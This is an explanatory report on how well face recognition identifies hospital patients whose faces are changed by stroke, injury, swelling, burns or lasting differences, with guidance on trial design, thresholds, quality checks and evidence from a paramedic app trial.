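Some direct evidence that facial asymmetry causes errors in neural networks comes from software that reads expressions rather than identifies people. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) asked 36 healthy people and 36 patients with palsy on one side of the face to imitate six emotions. For happiness, a group of expression classifiers correctly labelled 97% of the healthy people's pictures but only 58% of the patients'.

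The 42% failure rate among palsy patients does not necessarily apply to face matching, because identity networks learn to ignore expressions. The patients also had long-standing palsy with involuntary movements, unlike a fresh stroke, and the researchers photographed the two groups with different cameras.

To isolate the effect of asymmetry, Büchner and colleagues generated 200 artificial faces and gradually froze the left side of each while the right side changed expression. All 17 classifiers they tested responded less strongly to the intended expression as the face became less symmetrical.

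This makes it plausible that asymmetry would also shift an identity template, since developers of identity networks have probably used few pictures of people with palsy too. We cannot tell from the experiment how far the template would move or whether the score would fall below the threshold.

### Can a shared condition make strangers look alike?

Stroke could also lead a system to mistake one patient for another, if a droop made patients look more alike. A study of Down syndrome shows how large this effect can be when a condition shapes the whole face.

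In *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome*, Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues (2024) tested five algorithms on 1,058 pictures of 98 people, taken from YouTube videos. They knew of no earlier study of how accurately face recognition works for people with disabilities. To limit AdaFace to one false match in 1,000 comparisons, the threshold had to be 0.48 for people with Down syndrome, compared with 0.20 for a collection of celebrity photos. The other four algorithms, two of them commercial, also needed much higher thresholds for people with Down syndrome.

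Using the ordinary threshold of 0.20 for people with Down syndrome would be a serious mistake. AdaFace's scores for pairs of different people with the syndrome averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of those pairs would be wrongly matched.

Hospitals that search large databases should take particular care with patients who have Down syndrome. If one in 1,000 people has the syndrome, a gallery of 200,000 would include 200 of them. Even at a threshold of 0.40, AdaFace falsely matched 1% of pairs of different people with the syndrome, so a search for one such patient would return two wrong people on average.

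The study does not show how often the software would fail to recognise someone with Down syndrome. Each person's pictures came from a single video, so they were much more alike than a bedside photo and an old portrait would be. The researchers left out the false non-match rates for that reason.

Stroke probably raises false matches far less than Down syndrome does. People with Down syndrome share several features, such as slanted eyes, a flat bridge of the nose and a small chin, while two stroke patients share at most a lopsided mouth, which may droop on opposite sides. But if a hospital took reference photos of all its stroke ward patients, it would be sensible to check whether different patients' photos had higher similarity scores than usual.

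### What to expect after a stroke

A leading algorithm will probably still match a patient who has had a mild stroke to a good recent reference photo if the new photo is clear and frontal and the face is relaxed. A small droop at rest moves fewer features than many of the operations in the surgery tests, which produced very few misses. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, so putting a percentage on it would be misleading.

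This expectation is much weaker for severe strokes. The eye region is more likely to be affected, the whole cheek may sag, and gravity may pull the slack side further when the patient lies on it. The head may also stay turned to one side, so the photographer has to move.

If a patient is lying down with closed eyes and an oxygen mask, these conditions may reduce accuracy more than the palsy does, since a similar combination probably caused most of the failures in Hiroshima. The mask would also hide most of the droop, so the software would have to compare the eye region, which a stroke usually changes less. Nobody has tested whether the palsy would lower the match rate further.

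Staff can treat a failed face match after a stroke as weak evidence that the patient is someone else. If they have a name from the chart or a relative, they should check it against a wristband, documents or a date of birth rather than discard it because the software found no match.

### Wounds and broken bones

Many unidentified patients arrive after traffic accidents and assaults, often with facial injuries. Broach, Yong and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Facial Recognition Software to Identify Disaster Victims With Facial Injuries*, studied the related problem of identifying disaster victims from relatives' photos of missing people. They photographed 106 volunteers before and after painting realistic wounds on their faces, then used commercial software to compare these pictures with photos from the volunteers' own collections.

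The software returned the correct person 39% to 45% of the time with those personal photos, and more than 90% of the time in most situations with reference photos of optimal quality.

The wounds therefore explain only a small part of the failures. If the software succeeded on 45% of searches with personal photos and 90% with good ones, at least 45 of every 100 searches with personal photos failed because of the photo and not the wound alone. Personal photos often show people laughing, looking away, wearing sunglasses or standing far from the camera.

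If staff ask a family for a photo, it should therefore be recent and sharp, and show the patient facing the camera with a relaxed expression. A picture of a passport or driving licence may work better than a holiday photo.

The 40% figure is a poor estimate of what a hospital would get today, because the software is at least nine years old and algorithms have improved greatly since. Current ones would probably do much better with family photos, because developers have trained them on millions of informal pictures from the web.

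The make-up wounds, however, were an easier test than real ones would be. Make-up can imitate blood, cuts and bruises, but it cannot break a jaw, knock out teeth or swell an eye shut. Real injuries also come with dressings, neck collars and breathing tubes. The closest evidence on displaced bones is the low average score after facial bone surgery, but those patients had healed before posing for a good photo.

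Broach and colleagues argue that correctly matching 40% of victims would still help someone trying to identify hundreds or thousands of people. Their argument is reasonable if a person checks each suggestion before telling a family. In an emergency department, staff might act on a name within minutes, so they would also need to know how often the software suggests the wrong person.

### Swelling, weight loss and burns

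Swelling changes the face temporarily, but staff may need to identify the patient during that time. After jaw surgery, fluid leaks from the blood vessels into the surrounding tissue and makes it swell. According to *Trueness and precision of smartphone-based 3D scan*, the swelling is most evident in the first 48 to 72 hours and may last for months.

None of the surgery tests measured face matching at peak swelling. The app in Seoul recognised children after facial operations, but Jeon and colleagues tested most of them on the day of surgery, before any swelling would normally peak.

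The location of the swelling probably matters as much as its size. If each cheek swells outwards by 1 cm, a face 15 cm wide becomes 13% wider, but the eyes, nose and mouth may stay in nearly the same places. Swollen eyelids are likely to cause more trouble, because alignment depends on the eyes. Staff should never press on a swollen face for a photo.

When a patient's face is swollen, staff can sometimes identify the patient another way and try the camera again once the swelling goes down. Swelling of the lips and eyelids from an allergic reaction can appear within minutes and settle within days, but swelling from fluid given in intensive care may take longer.

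Some illnesses also make a face thinner. O'Sullivan‐Steben, Galarneau and Kildea (2025), in *Development of a defacing algorithm*, compared CT scans of 70 patients with head and neck cancer. Each patient had a second scan, typically at least a week after the first, because doctors needed to revise the treatment plan, which is often a sign of weight loss or other changes in the body. The researchers turned the scans into plain white models of the face and ran a version of FaceNet on pictures of the models.

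The software matched 68 of the 70 patients, but it also accepted 258 of 2,415 pairs of different patients (11%) as matches, too many for the threshold to be usable on a ward. The models lacked skin colour, eyebrows and hair, which help tell people apart, so ordinary photographs might give better results. The test suggests that the overall shape of the face remained fairly recognisable over a short period of treatment.

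The effect of burns is harder to judge because none of these studies reports matching results for burned faces separately. A fresh burn can combine swelling, changed skin colour and dressings, and scars may later tighten and pull on the eyelids, nose or mouth. Any old burns among the children in Seoul would also have appeared in their reference photos, which makes recognising such a child much easier than matching a newly burned adult to a passport photo.

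Until face search has been tested on patients with serious facial burns, staff should not expect it to identify them. Fingerprints, tattoos, belongings or relatives may be more useful, although burns can also damage fingerprints and tattoos.

### People whom face recognition already turns away

People with scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and other lasting differences already use face recognition at airports and on their phones. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) reports a survey of their experiences. The organisation, which campaigns for people with facial differences, received 60 usable responses, most from the UK and US. Of the respondents, 77% said their condition made their face asymmetrical, and 58% said it affected how their face moved.

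The percentages below cover only people who had tried each technology.

| Technology | Always worked | Never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 27% | 12% |
| Bank and similar secure apps | 21% | 14% |
| Photo apps that sort pictures by person | 25% | 4% |
| Unlocking a phone | 19% | 8% |

For the remaining respondents, the technology worked some of the time. At e-gates, 46% said that it worked only "sometimes" or "occasionally".

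These figures don't measure how often face recognition fails for people with facial differences in general. The organisation recruited through social media and its partners, and people who had had trouble were probably more likely to answer. It also had no comparison group, and e-gates and phones sometimes reject people with ordinary faces too. The 60 respondents had so many different conditions that the organisation could not work out which ones caused the most trouble.

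The written comments are more useful because they describe failures that a hospital could prevent. One person with a permanently swollen eye said that passport machines kept prompting them to open their eyes. Another could not register with a telehealth company because its software didn't match their face to their ID photo and no staff were available to help. Someone else had trouble with an iPhone at different stages of healing.

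Some of these failures may come from liveness checks. The organisation suggests that people whose faces move differently may fail tests that ask them to blink. Stroke patients who can't fully close one eye would also be at risk.

A distinctive face doesn't always make recognition less accurate. One respondent said their photo app recognised them more accurately than it recognised other people, probably because of a birthmark.

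Some people with facial differences have reported more serious consequences. Schneier (2025), in *Failures in Face Recognition*, quotes a WIRED article in which some said that failed face checks had kept them from using public services, while others had struggled to get financial services. Schneier, a security expert, calls for easy-to-use backup systems for when the main one fails. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, had already suggested that face recognition might work poorly for people with unusual features, but they presented this as a hypothesis to test.

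Several respondents found the failures embarrassing, especially in public. A nurse whose app rejects a patient should say that the scan didn't work and move on to another check, without discussing the patient's face or asking them to keep trying.

### When to take a new reference photo

Taking a new reference photo is the most direct remedy for a lasting change to the face. If the reference photo and later photos all show the droop, scar or altered jaw, the software no longer has to match a changed face to an unchanged one. This helps only patients whom the hospital will see again. When someone arrives unidentified after a first stroke, the photos on file will usually predate the stroke.

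There is no tested schedule for replacing photos, but the way faces heal suggests one.

| Change | Photo for the current stay | Longer-term photo |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Once staff have confirmed the patient's identity | At discharge, then at follow-up if the face has changed |
| Bell's palsy | Only if the patient needs repeated face checks | After recovery, or after several months if weakness remains |
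| Facial surgery or injury | Once identity is certain, with another if swelling changes the face greatly | When the swelling has gone, which can take months |
| Burns | When dressings no longer hide the main features | When the scars have settled, and again after reconstruction |

The timing of a new photo is hardest to plan after a stroke. Mild palsy can recover without treatment, but Eroglu and colleagues note that no large study has measured how many patients still have facial palsy after six months, so it makes little sense to set a date in advance. Staff can instead compare the patient's face with the photo on file at each routine visit.

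A patient's scores can also show when the stored photo is out of date. If staff keep confirming the patient's identity by wristband while the score drifts towards the threshold, they should replace the photo before the checks fail. One low score isn't enough reason to replace it, since a bad picture taken at the check can cause that too.

The hospital should keep the old photo as well as the new one, because a patient with Bell's palsy may look like their old photo again in a month, and a stroke patient may partly recover. Comparing the patient with both photos raises the chance of a false match, as using several bedside pictures does, so a search of a large gallery would need a stricter threshold.

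Staff should not let the software replace the photo automatically after each match, because one false match could put a stranger's face in the patient's record.

Updating the hospital's photo does not change the photo in the patient's passport or in any national database, so an ambulance crew who search such a database will still be comparing the patient with their old face. Patients with a lasting change can ask the passport office whether they need a new photo, and can carry a card with their name and medical details in the meantime.

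## Testing a system before relying on it

No published test shows how often a particular product will fail on a particular hospital's patients. Ngan and colleagues advise system owners to measure accuracy on their own pictures, because masks and other conditions affect some algorithms much more than others.

IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the US Department of Homeland Security's biometric test centre in Maryland, suggests that buyers use NIST's results to shortlist suppliers. Buyers would then test the shortlisted products with realistic pictures, galleries and people, and choose a supplier based on the results.

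### Agreeing on the rules first

Before anyone sees a result, the trial team should write down the task, the size of any gallery and the worst error rates it will accept. Otherwise the team may be tempted to set the limits at whatever the product achieves. A ward checking sleeping patients against their charts might accept a false match rate of one in 1,000, with up to 10% of patients left unmatched after two attempts. The team should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because extra attempts raise the false match rate.

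The ISO/IEC 19795 standards cover biometric testing. Part 1 explains how to count and report errors, Part 2 covers tests on stored images and in simulated settings, Part 6 covers tests in live use, and Part 10 covers differences between demographic groups. A hospital can ask its supplier for test reports that follow these standards.

### Photographing the patients

Staff should take each patient's reference photo as they would after launch, then photograph the patient again on a later day. Sirotin describes a test in which two photos of the same person got higher match scores for men than for women when the photos were taken on different days, but not when they were taken on the same day. A trial that takes both photos of each patient within ten minutes could miss such a difference.

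At the second session, a nurse photographs the patient both under standard conditions and under the difficult ones that matter on that ward, such as lying down in dim light. Each patient serves as their own control, as in the Hiroshima study, so differences between faces don't distort the comparison. The nurse varies the order of the conditions so that growing practice doesn't favour whichever comes last.

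Suppose 98 of 100 patients match under standard conditions and 90 match lying down in a mask. The patients whose result changed carry the information:

| | Match in a mask | Fail in a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Match under standard conditions | 89 | 9 |
| Fail under standard conditions | 1 | 1 |

The system's results differed with and without the mask for ten patients, and for nine of them it failed only with the mask. If the mask and posture made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. This is the same as the probability of getting nine or more heads or nine or more tails in ten coin tosses.

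The nurses who will use the system should take the test pictures, on both day and night shifts, with the ward's own tablets. Sadahide and colleagues ask for such a test because the photographer's experience can affect accuracy. The camera matters too. In work that Sirotin describes, researchers paired one matching program with 11 capture systems and found that the effect of skin lightness on the scores depended on which system they used.

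The test counts every patient the team tries to photograph. If the software finds no face, or the app refuses a picture because the patient's eyes are closed, the attempt counts as a failure. US airport tests reported by MeriTalk show how much these failures can matter. One system matched more than 99% of white volunteers and 98% of Black volunteers. In a test of another prototype, the software that finds a face before taking the picture succeeded only 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin.

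The team should report failures separately by condition, age, skin tone and diagnosis. Busch (2026), in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, notes that under ISO/IEC 19795-10, testers should not infer someone's demographic group from the face picture. This makes sense for skin tone because a dim room makes everyone look darker. Busch's group measures skin tone with a handheld colour meter on the forehead, cheeks and hands. A hospital without a meter could ask patients to choose their own shade from a printed scale.

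### Setting the threshold on different patients

The team should divide the patients into two groups at random, set the threshold on the first group and count errors only in the second. This avoids testing the threshold on the same people used to set it, as happened in Hiroshima. All the pictures of one person must go into the same group.

The first group of 200 patients contains 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs of different people. If the software compares each pair once, a false match rate of one in 1,000 means about 20 false matches, so the team sets the threshold at roughly the 20th highest score. The team then doesn't change the threshold, even if the second group's results are disappointing.

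*FaceQvec* (2021) describes a program that checks whether photos meet passport rules. The thresholds for its 25 tests were adjusted on one collection of photos and evaluated on another. For some of the tests, neither collection had more than a few photos that broke the rule, so the evaluation could not show how well those tests caught bad photos. A hospital trial with hardly any masked or sedated patients would likewise fail to show how well a system identifies them.

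The test patients must not be in the software's training data either. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested a network on a large photo collection, then tested it again without the people who also seemed to be in its training data. At a threshold allowing one false match in a million, the false non-match rate rose from 1.4% to 19.1%. Training had made the network score photos of different people it had seen before as unusually dissimilar, so a low threshold looked safe. If a supplier offers to adapt its software using the hospital's pictures, the hospital should withhold those of the test patients.

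### What zero errors can prove

A trial with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

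p ≈ 3/n

If a system misses none of the errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases tested, which statisticians call the rule of three. The eye hospital in Himeji, for example, tested its system on 150 deliberately wrong cases and caught them all. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3 in 150, or 2%.

The Seoul app made no false matches in 8,613 comparisons between different children. By the rule of three, its false match rate could be as high as 3/8,613, or about 0.035%. At that rate, a search of 50,000 people would return about 17 false matches.

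Even that limit is too optimistic because, as in Hiroshima, the comparisons reused the same faces and so were not independent. The 62 children form only 1,891 different pairs. Suppose one person in 50 has a reference photo that falsely matches 5% of strangers, perhaps because it is blurred, and nobody else's photo ever does. The overall false match rate is then 0.1%, and the chance of seeing no false match in 8,613 independent comparisons would be about 1 in 5,500. But a group of 62 people has a 29% chance of including nobody with such a photo, in which case comparing them with each other would produce no false matches, however many comparisons were made.

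*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) shows that ignoring the dependence between comparisons that involve the same people can make one algorithm look worse than another when the two are equally accurate. It recommends the adjusted Wilson interval, which replaces the number of comparisons with an effective number, estimated from how much the errors cluster around particular people. The effective number is never less than half the number of people. When there are no errors to estimate it from, the formula uses that minimum, n, and the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

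| Assumption about the Seoul comparisons | Effective number | Upper limit for the false match rate | Strangers returned by a search of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons independent | 8,613 | 0.035% | 17 |
| All pairs of children independent | 1,891 | 0.16% | 79 |
| Half the number of children | 31 | 11% | 5,500 |

The last row is very conservative. Dai and colleagues measured the dependence in a public test collection with 3,531 people and 15.6 million comparisons between different people. Those comparisons were equivalent to about 1.2 million independent ones at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 2.7 million at one in a million. Both figures are far more than half the number of people, but well below the 6.2 million pairs that 3,531 people can form.

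### How many people a trial needs

A trial that measures a false match rate should include enough people to produce false matches. A common minimum is 10 false matches, and a stricter minimum is 30. The table gives the number of people needed if every pair counts as one independent comparison. The last three rows come from Dai and colleagues, and the first row uses the same formula.

| False match rate | People needed for 10 expected false matches | People needed for 30 |
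|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 142 | 246 |
| One in 10,000 | 448 | 776 |
| One in 100,000 | 1,415 | 2,450 |
| One in a million | 4,473 | 7,747 |

These numbers are minimums because the pairs aren't fully independent. A ward can test a threshold for checking patients against their charts, but few hospitals could recruit enough patients to test a threshold for searching a large gallery. Hospitals could instead compare the reference photos already on file with each other, though this won't show whether oxygen masks make strangers look alike.

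Duplicate records would distort that test because matches between two records of the same person would be counted as false. In Dai and colleagues' collection, duplicates raised the threshold for one false match in 10 million so high that the network rejected 72% of same-person pairs. After the researchers merged the duplicates, it rejected 3.6%.

False non-matches are common enough that testing for them takes far fewer people. Suppose a hospital would accept a system that fails on 2% of stroke patients but not one that fails on 10%. The hospital photographs a fixed number of stroke patients, once each, and accepts the system if it fails on no more than a set number of them. In each row below, a system with a true failure rate of 10% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

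| Stroke patients | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% |
| 76 | 3 | 93% |

Testing 29 patients without a failure is enough to rule out a 10% failure rate, but even a good system would fail at least once in that test nearly half the time. About 60 to 80 patients is a sensible target. Ten pictures each of eight patients are no substitute for 80 patients, because the system will probably fail on most pictures of a patient whose face is hard to match.

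The hospital needs to test the same number of patients from each group whose failure rate it wants to know. If a trial of 300 patients includes only 30 with dark skin and the system recognises them all, its failure rate for such patients could still be nearly 10%.

### Software that judges the picture

In April 2025, ISO published the full international standard for picture-quality checks, ISO/IEC 29794-5 (ISO, 2025). It defines an overall score and 21 narrower kinds of measurement. These cover the camera and setting, such as sharpness, exposure and an even background, and the person, such as open eyes, a neutral expression and an uncovered face.

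OFIQ is free software that makes these measurements. Its overall score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a neural network called MagFace, which produces longer templates for faces that are easier to recognise. Cosine similarity ignores a template's length, so the length can be used to indicate quality. The specific measures are often simple geometry. For example, to check for an open mouth, OFIQ divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the chin to the midpoint between the eyes.

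A patient who is easy to match can do badly on many of these measures at once:

| Measure | Why a bedside picture may score badly |
|---|---|
| Eyes open | The patient is asleep or sedated |
| Mouth closed | The jaw is slack, or a tube holds the mouth open |
| Face and mouth uncovered | An oxygen mask or tape covers part of the face |
| Head position | The nurse can't get the camera directly in front of the face |
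| Even background | Pillow creases, bed rails and tubing surround the head |
| Exposure | The ward is dark |
| No head covering | The patient wears a bandage or surgical cap |

An app that requires a pass on every quality measure may reject every picture of a ventilated patient. The standard itself sets no pass marks, according to *OFIQ*, a set of answers from eu-LISA, the EU agency that helps maintain the software. A separate document, ISO/IEC 25722, is meant to recommend pass marks for three uses: photos for identity documents, photos for enrolment, and live pictures for immediate comparison with a stored one. A bedside check is most like the third.

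Evaluators test a quality check by discarding the pictures it scores lowest and measuring how much the false non-match rate falls among the rest. Busch reports that OFIQ's overall score did best in NIST's test of this kind. But Sirotin and others tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems for the Department of Homeland Security and found it of very little use for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had scored very low, and discarding such pictures did little to reduce errors. Retaking them sometimes didn't improve quality significantly either.

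Busch objects that the study's dataset size and choice of recognition systems make it less relevant to OFIQ's intended users, as Biometric Update reports in *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. The two findings are compatible, since the best available predictor of failure may still be a weak one. For a hospital with a good matcher, the department's result is the more useful warning because it shows what a strict filter could throw away.

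Exposure checks can also treat patients unequally. IDEMIA (2024), a face recognition supplier, set OFIQ's measures to discard 1% of pictures of people with lighter skin and found that the brightness and dynamic range checks performed much worse for people with darker skin. eu-LISA acknowledges that the exposure measures vary between groups and says new ones are being developed for OFIQ 2, due in 2027.

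During the trial, the hospital can use the quality check to score every picture without rejecting any. Suppose 5 of 100 pictures fail to match, and the check would have rejected 60, including 3 of those 5. Rejecting those 60 would lose 57 usable pictures, and 2 of the remaining 40 would still fail, the same 5% rate as before. In that case, the hospital should not use the check to reject pictures. The check might still help choose the best of several pictures, as the department's researchers also suggest.

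### Updates and monitoring

Suppliers update their algorithms often, and IDSL advises buyers to keep validating them after purchase. A new version may score faces on a slightly different scale. If all scores rise by 0.03 and the threshold stays the same, the system will recognise more patients but also accept more strangers, and staff will notice only the better recognition of patients.

With patients' permission, the hospital can keep a fixed set of test pictures and try each new software version on them before installing it. If the scores change, the team sets a new threshold using half of the patients and checks it on the other half. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and let the hospital postpone or reverse them. The hospital should repeat the test when it gets new tablets or updates the camera's own software.

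After launch, the log should record the score, software version, device and ward for each scan, along with any failure to find a face. A ward that makes 200 checks a week with a normal failure rate of 5% can expect 10 failures a week, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. Thirteen failures in a week is unremarkable, but 20 needs an explanation, such as a scratched lens or a new type of oxygen mask. A fall in the average score may reveal the same problem earlier.

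Routine checks reveal very little about false matches because nearly every patient already has the right chart. The hospital can test for false matches in the background by comparing each week's bedside pictures with other inpatients' reference photos and deleting the results once it has counted the matches. Comparing 200 pictures with the photos of 500 other patients gives 100,000 comparisons, so a false match rate of one in 1,000 should produce about 100 matches. Because the same faces appear in many comparisons, a moderate change in the count from one week to the next may mean only that different patients are on the ward.

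### A study that would answer the stroke question

To find out whether software recognises people after a stroke, researchers need photos taken before it. These could come from earlier hospital visits, passports or driving licences. The researchers would record how old each photo was and report how many patients had no usable photo.

A nurse would take the first bedside picture on the day of admission, as soon as treatment allows, and others after three days, at discharge and after three and six months. At each session, a clinician who doesn't know the similarity score would grade the facial palsy. The study should include people with breathing tubes and those who can't follow instructions. Many could not consent on the first day, so an ethics committee would have to allow a relative to give permission instead, and the pictures would be deleted if the patient later objected.

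A low score would not by itself show that the stroke caused it. Grother notes that ageing lowers same-person scores even when both pictures are good, and Grother (2021) lists injury, surgery and facial hair as other causes. The best controls are probably stroke patients without facial palsy. They lie in the same beds under the same lights, often with the same equipment, and researchers can match them to the patients with palsy by age, sex and the age of the old photo. If a drooping face makes matching harder, the patients with palsy should score lower on admission, and the gap should narrow as their faces recover. The comparison over time should include only people photographed at both points, because otherwise deaths among the most severely affected patients could look like recovery.

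A study needs about 140 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% failure rate in one group and a 2% rate in the other. This is more than in the earlier table because both rates are now uncertain. If half of stroke patients have facial palsy and 70% have a usable old photo, 400 admissions would supply 140 patients with palsy and 140 without. Pairing patients across the groups would leave some without a match, so the researchers should recruit more.

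A smaller study could first compare patients' scores at admission and recovery. If the scores rise by an average of 0.020, and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.030, about 20 patients would be enough to detect the change. This study would show whether palsy affects the template at all, but not how often a hospital's software would reject the right patient.

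## Using a face scan when the patient cannot answer

On 3 December 2026, Los Angeles General Medical Center asked the public to help identify a man, apparently in his mid- to late 50s, who had been there since 8 November (*Hospital Seeks ID of Patient Found in Downtown LA on Nov. 8*, 2026). A face search might have suggested a name on the first night, if the gallery held his photo. Staff would then have had to decide whether to believe the name and how to use it.

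### The Miami trial

Misra and colleagues tested whether a face recognition app helps paramedics with such patients. They ran the trial in May and June 2022 and published it in October 2026. They randomly assigned 99 paramedics from one fire-rescue agency to two groups. Everyone received a three-minute tutorial and a tablet with the app, ERinfo, which matches faces using Amazon's Rekognition service. Each paramedic then assessed an actor playing a confused patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection).

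The groups differed only in what the database contained. The researchers had uploaded the actor's photo and an invented medical history for the app group but nothing for the control group, so a scan in the control group could not find a match. They did not tell the paramedics, actors or evaluators who was in which group, though a paramedic whose scan produced a name could guess.

| Outcome | Photo in database (48 paramedics) | No photo (42 paramedics) |
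|---|---|---|
| Said they had identified the patient | 40 (83.3%) | 9 (21.4%) |
| Said they had found key medical information | 30 (62.5%) | 4 (9.5%) |
| Chose the patient's preferred hospital | 27 (56.3%) | 10 (23.8%) |

Treatment did not differ significantly between the groups. Both followed the agency's sepsis protocol, which is the same for every patient. The app displayed a penicillin allergy, but this agency's crews don't give antibiotics, so the warning could not change what they did. It might have mattered in an agency whose crews give antibiotics, or after the patient reached hospital.

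The choice of hospital is the most reliable of the three results because evaluators recorded it, while the first two rows come from the paramedics' own answers. Three hospitals were equally far away, and one had recently treated the patient. The agency's rule was to take patients with no known preference to a different hospital. Even with the record available, 21 of the 48 paramedics in the app group did not choose the preferred hospital. Participants ranked the patient's preferred hospital second to last among eight pieces of information. About 81% of all 90 paramedics believed they had made the right transport decision, but only 37 (41%) had.

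The analysis excluded 8 of the 50 people in the control group but only 1 of the 49 in the app group, mostly because of incomplete questionnaires. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the result. Even if all eight excluded controls had identified the patient and the excluded app user had not, the identification rate would still be 82% in the app group and 34% in the control group.

### Why 83% is not the software's match rate

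Using the app was optional, and paramedics who asked whether they should use it were told only "If you want." The eight participants in the app group who did not identify the patient may not have used the tablet, or they may have taken a bad picture or overlooked the result. Misra and colleagues don't report how many people scanned the face or how many scans failed, so readers cannot calculate the software's match rate.

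"Identified" meant that the paramedic agreed or strongly agreed with a statement on a five-point scale. The researchers did not ask for the name. Nine controls agreed even though the app could not have given them one, so some participants evidently answered generously. If paramedics in the app group who had not identified the patient overclaimed at the same rate, the true number x would satisfy

x + (48 − x) × 9/42 = 40

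which gives about 38 instead of 40. The correction is small, so the app's benefit remains large.

The trial also made identification easier than it would be on the street. Every patient in the app group had a photo in the database. The actors were awake and followed instructions, and none had a mask, an injured face or facial palsy. If only 40% of real patients had enrolled, the app would identify about 32% of all patients at the same success rate.

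The controls' scans, at most 50 in all, produced no false matches. By the rule of three, the chance of a false match per search could still be as high as 6%. The paper doesn't give the size of the database, and that limit would not apply to a larger one. The evaluators timed each encounter, but the paper doesn't compare the times, so it doesn't show whether scanning delayed care.

### What is known of real use

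In January 2025, Gulf News' *Arab Health 2025* (2025) reported that Dubai's ambulance service would launch its app by mid-2025. The service planned to start with unidentified patients and later use the app in all emergencies, because scanning a face is quicker than scanning an identity card.

As of December 2026, the service does not appear to have announced a launch or published any results. *Dubai Corporation for Ambulance Services showcases advanced solutions to enhance emergency preparedness* (Dubai Media Office, 2026) describes the service's digital systems at a health fair in February 2026. It mentions links to the Emirates ID system but not face recognition. This omission doesn't show that the service dropped the app, but the Dubai project is not evidence that the method works on patients.

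Dubai has a better gallery than most places. Citizens and foreign residents both need an Emirates ID, and the government plans to replace the physical card with face recognition, according to Gulf News' *Soon, your face will replace your Emirates ID*. Tourists don't have an Emirates ID, so a search would miss them.

In the US, companies have mostly asked people to enrol themselves. ERinfo launched its face recognition service in 2021 and invited the public to upload a photo and medical history, Biometric Update reported. FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, has since certified the app for relevance to responders, data security and reliability of service, but not for how accurately it matches faces.

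Biometric Update's *Biometric wallet, facial recognition deployed for patients in US, Israel* describes two projects from 2022: a similar records app called LifeWallet and a new emergency room with face recognition at Ichilov Hospital in Tel Aviv. In 2023, Acadian Ambulance, a large US company, adopted software from Duality Health. Biometric Update's *US ambulance company adopts face biometrics for patient identification* links that project to billing as well as safety, citing a survey that attributed about 35% of denied insurance claims to inaccurate patient identification or information. A system can therefore pay for itself by matching conscious patients to their insurance, even if it never identifies an unconscious patient.

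Dubai's ambulance project appears to be the only one of its kind announced in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent use outside healthcare is in disaster response. *Facetagr offers facial recognition to ID missing Nepal flood victims* (Macdonald, 2026) describes a partnership between two companies to compare faces in photos and videos with people reported missing. None of these projects seems to have published error rates for unconscious patients. The eye hospital in Himeji has published figures from routine use, but its staff already know which patients to expect.

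### How well people can check a match

ERinfo shows the paramedic the new photo and the enrolled one side by side so that the paramedic can reject a false match. But most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, so the paramedic may still miss one.

In *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, Carragher and Hancock (2020) showed 138 people in the UK pairs of photos and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The first test used two photos of each person, taken on the same day with different cameras. Participants judged 82.4% of the unmasked pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The second test used internet photos that differed in light, pose and expression. Half of the pairs showed celebrities and half showed models nobody recognised.

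The researchers digitally added surgical masks to one or both photos and measured sensitivity, or d′, which separates skill from a habit of answering "same" or "different":

d′ = z(share of same-person pairs called "same") − z(share of different-person pairs called "same")

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who answers "same" for 86% of same-person pairs and 14% of different-person pairs has z values of 1.08 and −1.08, so d′ is 2.16. The average d′ for unmasked faces in the first test was also 2.16. The table converts each average d′ into the accuracy of a viewer who favours neither answer.

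| Faces | No masks | One face masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, photos from the same day | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Strangers, varied internet photos | 72% | 62% | 61% |
| Celebrities the viewer knew | 91% | 82% | 81% |

The first figure is higher than the measured 82.4% because real viewers varied in skill and some did favour one answer.

The middle row is the closest to comparing a bedside picture with an old passport photo. At 72% accuracy, a reviewer would accept 28 of every 100 wrong candidates and reject 28 of every 100 right ones. The test used pairs of people who looked alike, which makes it harder than comparing random strangers. But a face search also tends to return lookalikes, since it picks the most similar faces out of thousands.

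Experience in matching faces may not help much. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which passport officers made about as many errors as untrained students, and other studies in which people found it just as hard to compare a photo with a live person.

Software usually did better than people. A neural network from the University of Surrey made no mistakes on the unmasked pairs of the first test and only one in each masked version. It had trouble with the internet photos when only one face was masked. For strangers, its average score for same-person pairs fell from 74 to 41, just above its threshold of 40, so it rejected many pairs that did show the same person. Overruling good software on a clear picture of an uncovered face may therefore make the result worse. A second opinion is more useful when the picture is poor.

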